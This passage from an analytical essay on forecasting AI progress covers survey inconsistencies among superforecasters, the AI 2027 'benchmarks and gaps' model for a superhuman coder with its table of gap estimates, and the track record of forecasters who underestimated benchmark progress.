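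A headline could truthfully report any of these as what superforecasters think about advanced AI. The first also came from the tournament, which rewarded accuracy, while the other two came from a later survey that didn't.

Some answers in the survey were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.8% chance of the same growth by 2070 when the question called it transformative AI. The experts answered 10% and 16%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date can't have the lower probability. The phrase "transformative AI" apparently made people consider AI as a cause, which they had neglected when the question mentioned only growth.

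Sometimes a survey question doesn't ask for the probability it is used to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. It once asked members what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, then reported the predicted shares as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that a member who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario will answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that. She is predicting her colleagues' choices, and her answer needn't match the probability she gives to slow progress.

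### Forecasts that list the gaps one by one

A forecaster can list the remaining gaps and estimate how long each will take to close, instead of looking up how long past gaps took. The best-known attempt is the "benchmarks and gaps" model that accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used it to predict when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

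The model starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score. Lifland and Jurkovic then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. They also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for the same estimates. The table gives the medians.

| What the system must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
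|---|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Work far faster and more cheaply than people | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
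| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected the first gap to close sooner than the other two forecasts did, but they allowed three to six times as long for working without ready-made tests. The quick gains of the past came on tasks with checkable answers, so the precedents bear most directly on the second estimate.

The sum of the medians is lower than the model's own estimate of the work, because delays are lopsided. If two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months, each has a median of 3, and the medians add up to 6. But the two together take at least 21 months more than half the time, because that happens whenever either one takes 20. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this error by simulating thousands of combinations, with ranges as wide as 0.8 to 45 months for a single gap. Anyone who adds up best guesses in their head will make it, and it could explain some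 of the optimism of Kahneman's curriculum team.

The model then shortens the total, because AI should speed up AI research along the way. In April 2025 it gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May, Lifland revised the model after criticism, and his median moved to 2030. In December 2025 a note disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated the speed-up and moved the median by about nine months. Another note that month warned that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. All three had already adopted later dates than the model's for their overall forecasts, partly to allow for things it left out. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains more generally that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

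Another critique, *Comments on AI 2027*, argues that this way of forecasting has a bad history, because people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires and discover new gaps once the original ones close. Patel made the same point to Amodei about continual learning. In reply to the critique, Lifland said it was generally clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave a system far from superhuman coding. But he agreed that the history was worth remembering, and gave the example of people who once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The model allows for undiscovered gaps in its "anything else" row. FutureSearch's allowance was about three to five times as long as the others', and there is no record to show who was right.

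AI 2027's forecasts have so far been somewhat too fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reassessment by the same project, estimated that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At that speed, an event the scenario placed 24 months away would take 27 to 34 months. This record can't yet show whether the list of gaps is complete, because a gap missing from the list causes no delay until the others have closed.

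### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament has produced the most systematic check so far. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* names three tests on which language models did significantly better than forecasters had expected: MATH, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

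More recent forecasts seem to have the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. One revision is weak evidence of bias, but a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should make a larger revision now.

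Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would be a mistake, though, because forecasters have erred in different directions on different kinds of questions. AI results beat expectations on tests with fixed questions and checkable answers. Forecasts about products that people have to rely on have often been too early, as with Brin and Musk on cars, and Suleyman and Altman on hallucination. Anyone who wants to correct for these errors has to decide which group a new forecast belongs to. A prediction about a hallucination benchmark belongs with the tests, while a prediction that lawyers will stop checking citations belongs with the products.

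Forecasters also tend to be overconfident, whether they expect a lot from AI or a little. In a questionnaire, Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about how the best AI system would rank against the other entrants in a major programming contest. Someone who knew nothing could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but people gave ranges so narrow, and in such different places, that no outcome can fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show that they were overconfident before any of the answers were known. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports the same overconfidence on all of the questions, both from people who expected AI to take everyone's job and from people who thought it a fad. Perhaps professional forecasters would have done better.

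Ren and Khoja have published forecasts precise enough to check, and one already looks right. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would complete eight-hour software tasks at least half the time by March 2027, and by METR's estimate Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026. But one correct forecast at 90% is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and Ren and Khoja warn that their questions are closely correlated. If AI progress in general turns out faster than most people expect, they will be right about many questions for the same reason, so those successes shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. A general slowdown would likewise make them wrong about many questions at once.

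The precedent and the technical case both deserve some weight, and the simplest compromise is to average them. For continual learning in December 2025, assuming heavy effort was just beginning, the mixture gives a 48% chance of closure by the end of 2028 and Ren and Khoja give 80%, for an average of 64%. If the gap is still open a year later, as it seems to be, both numbers have to fall, because less time remains and the fast class has become less likely. The mixture now gives 33%. Ren and Khoja's 80%, treated as a constant hazard rate, becomes 66%, and the average is about 50%. A forecaster who still says 64% needs to justify it with something that happened during 2026, such as the gains from separate memories, and say how much it raised the estimate.
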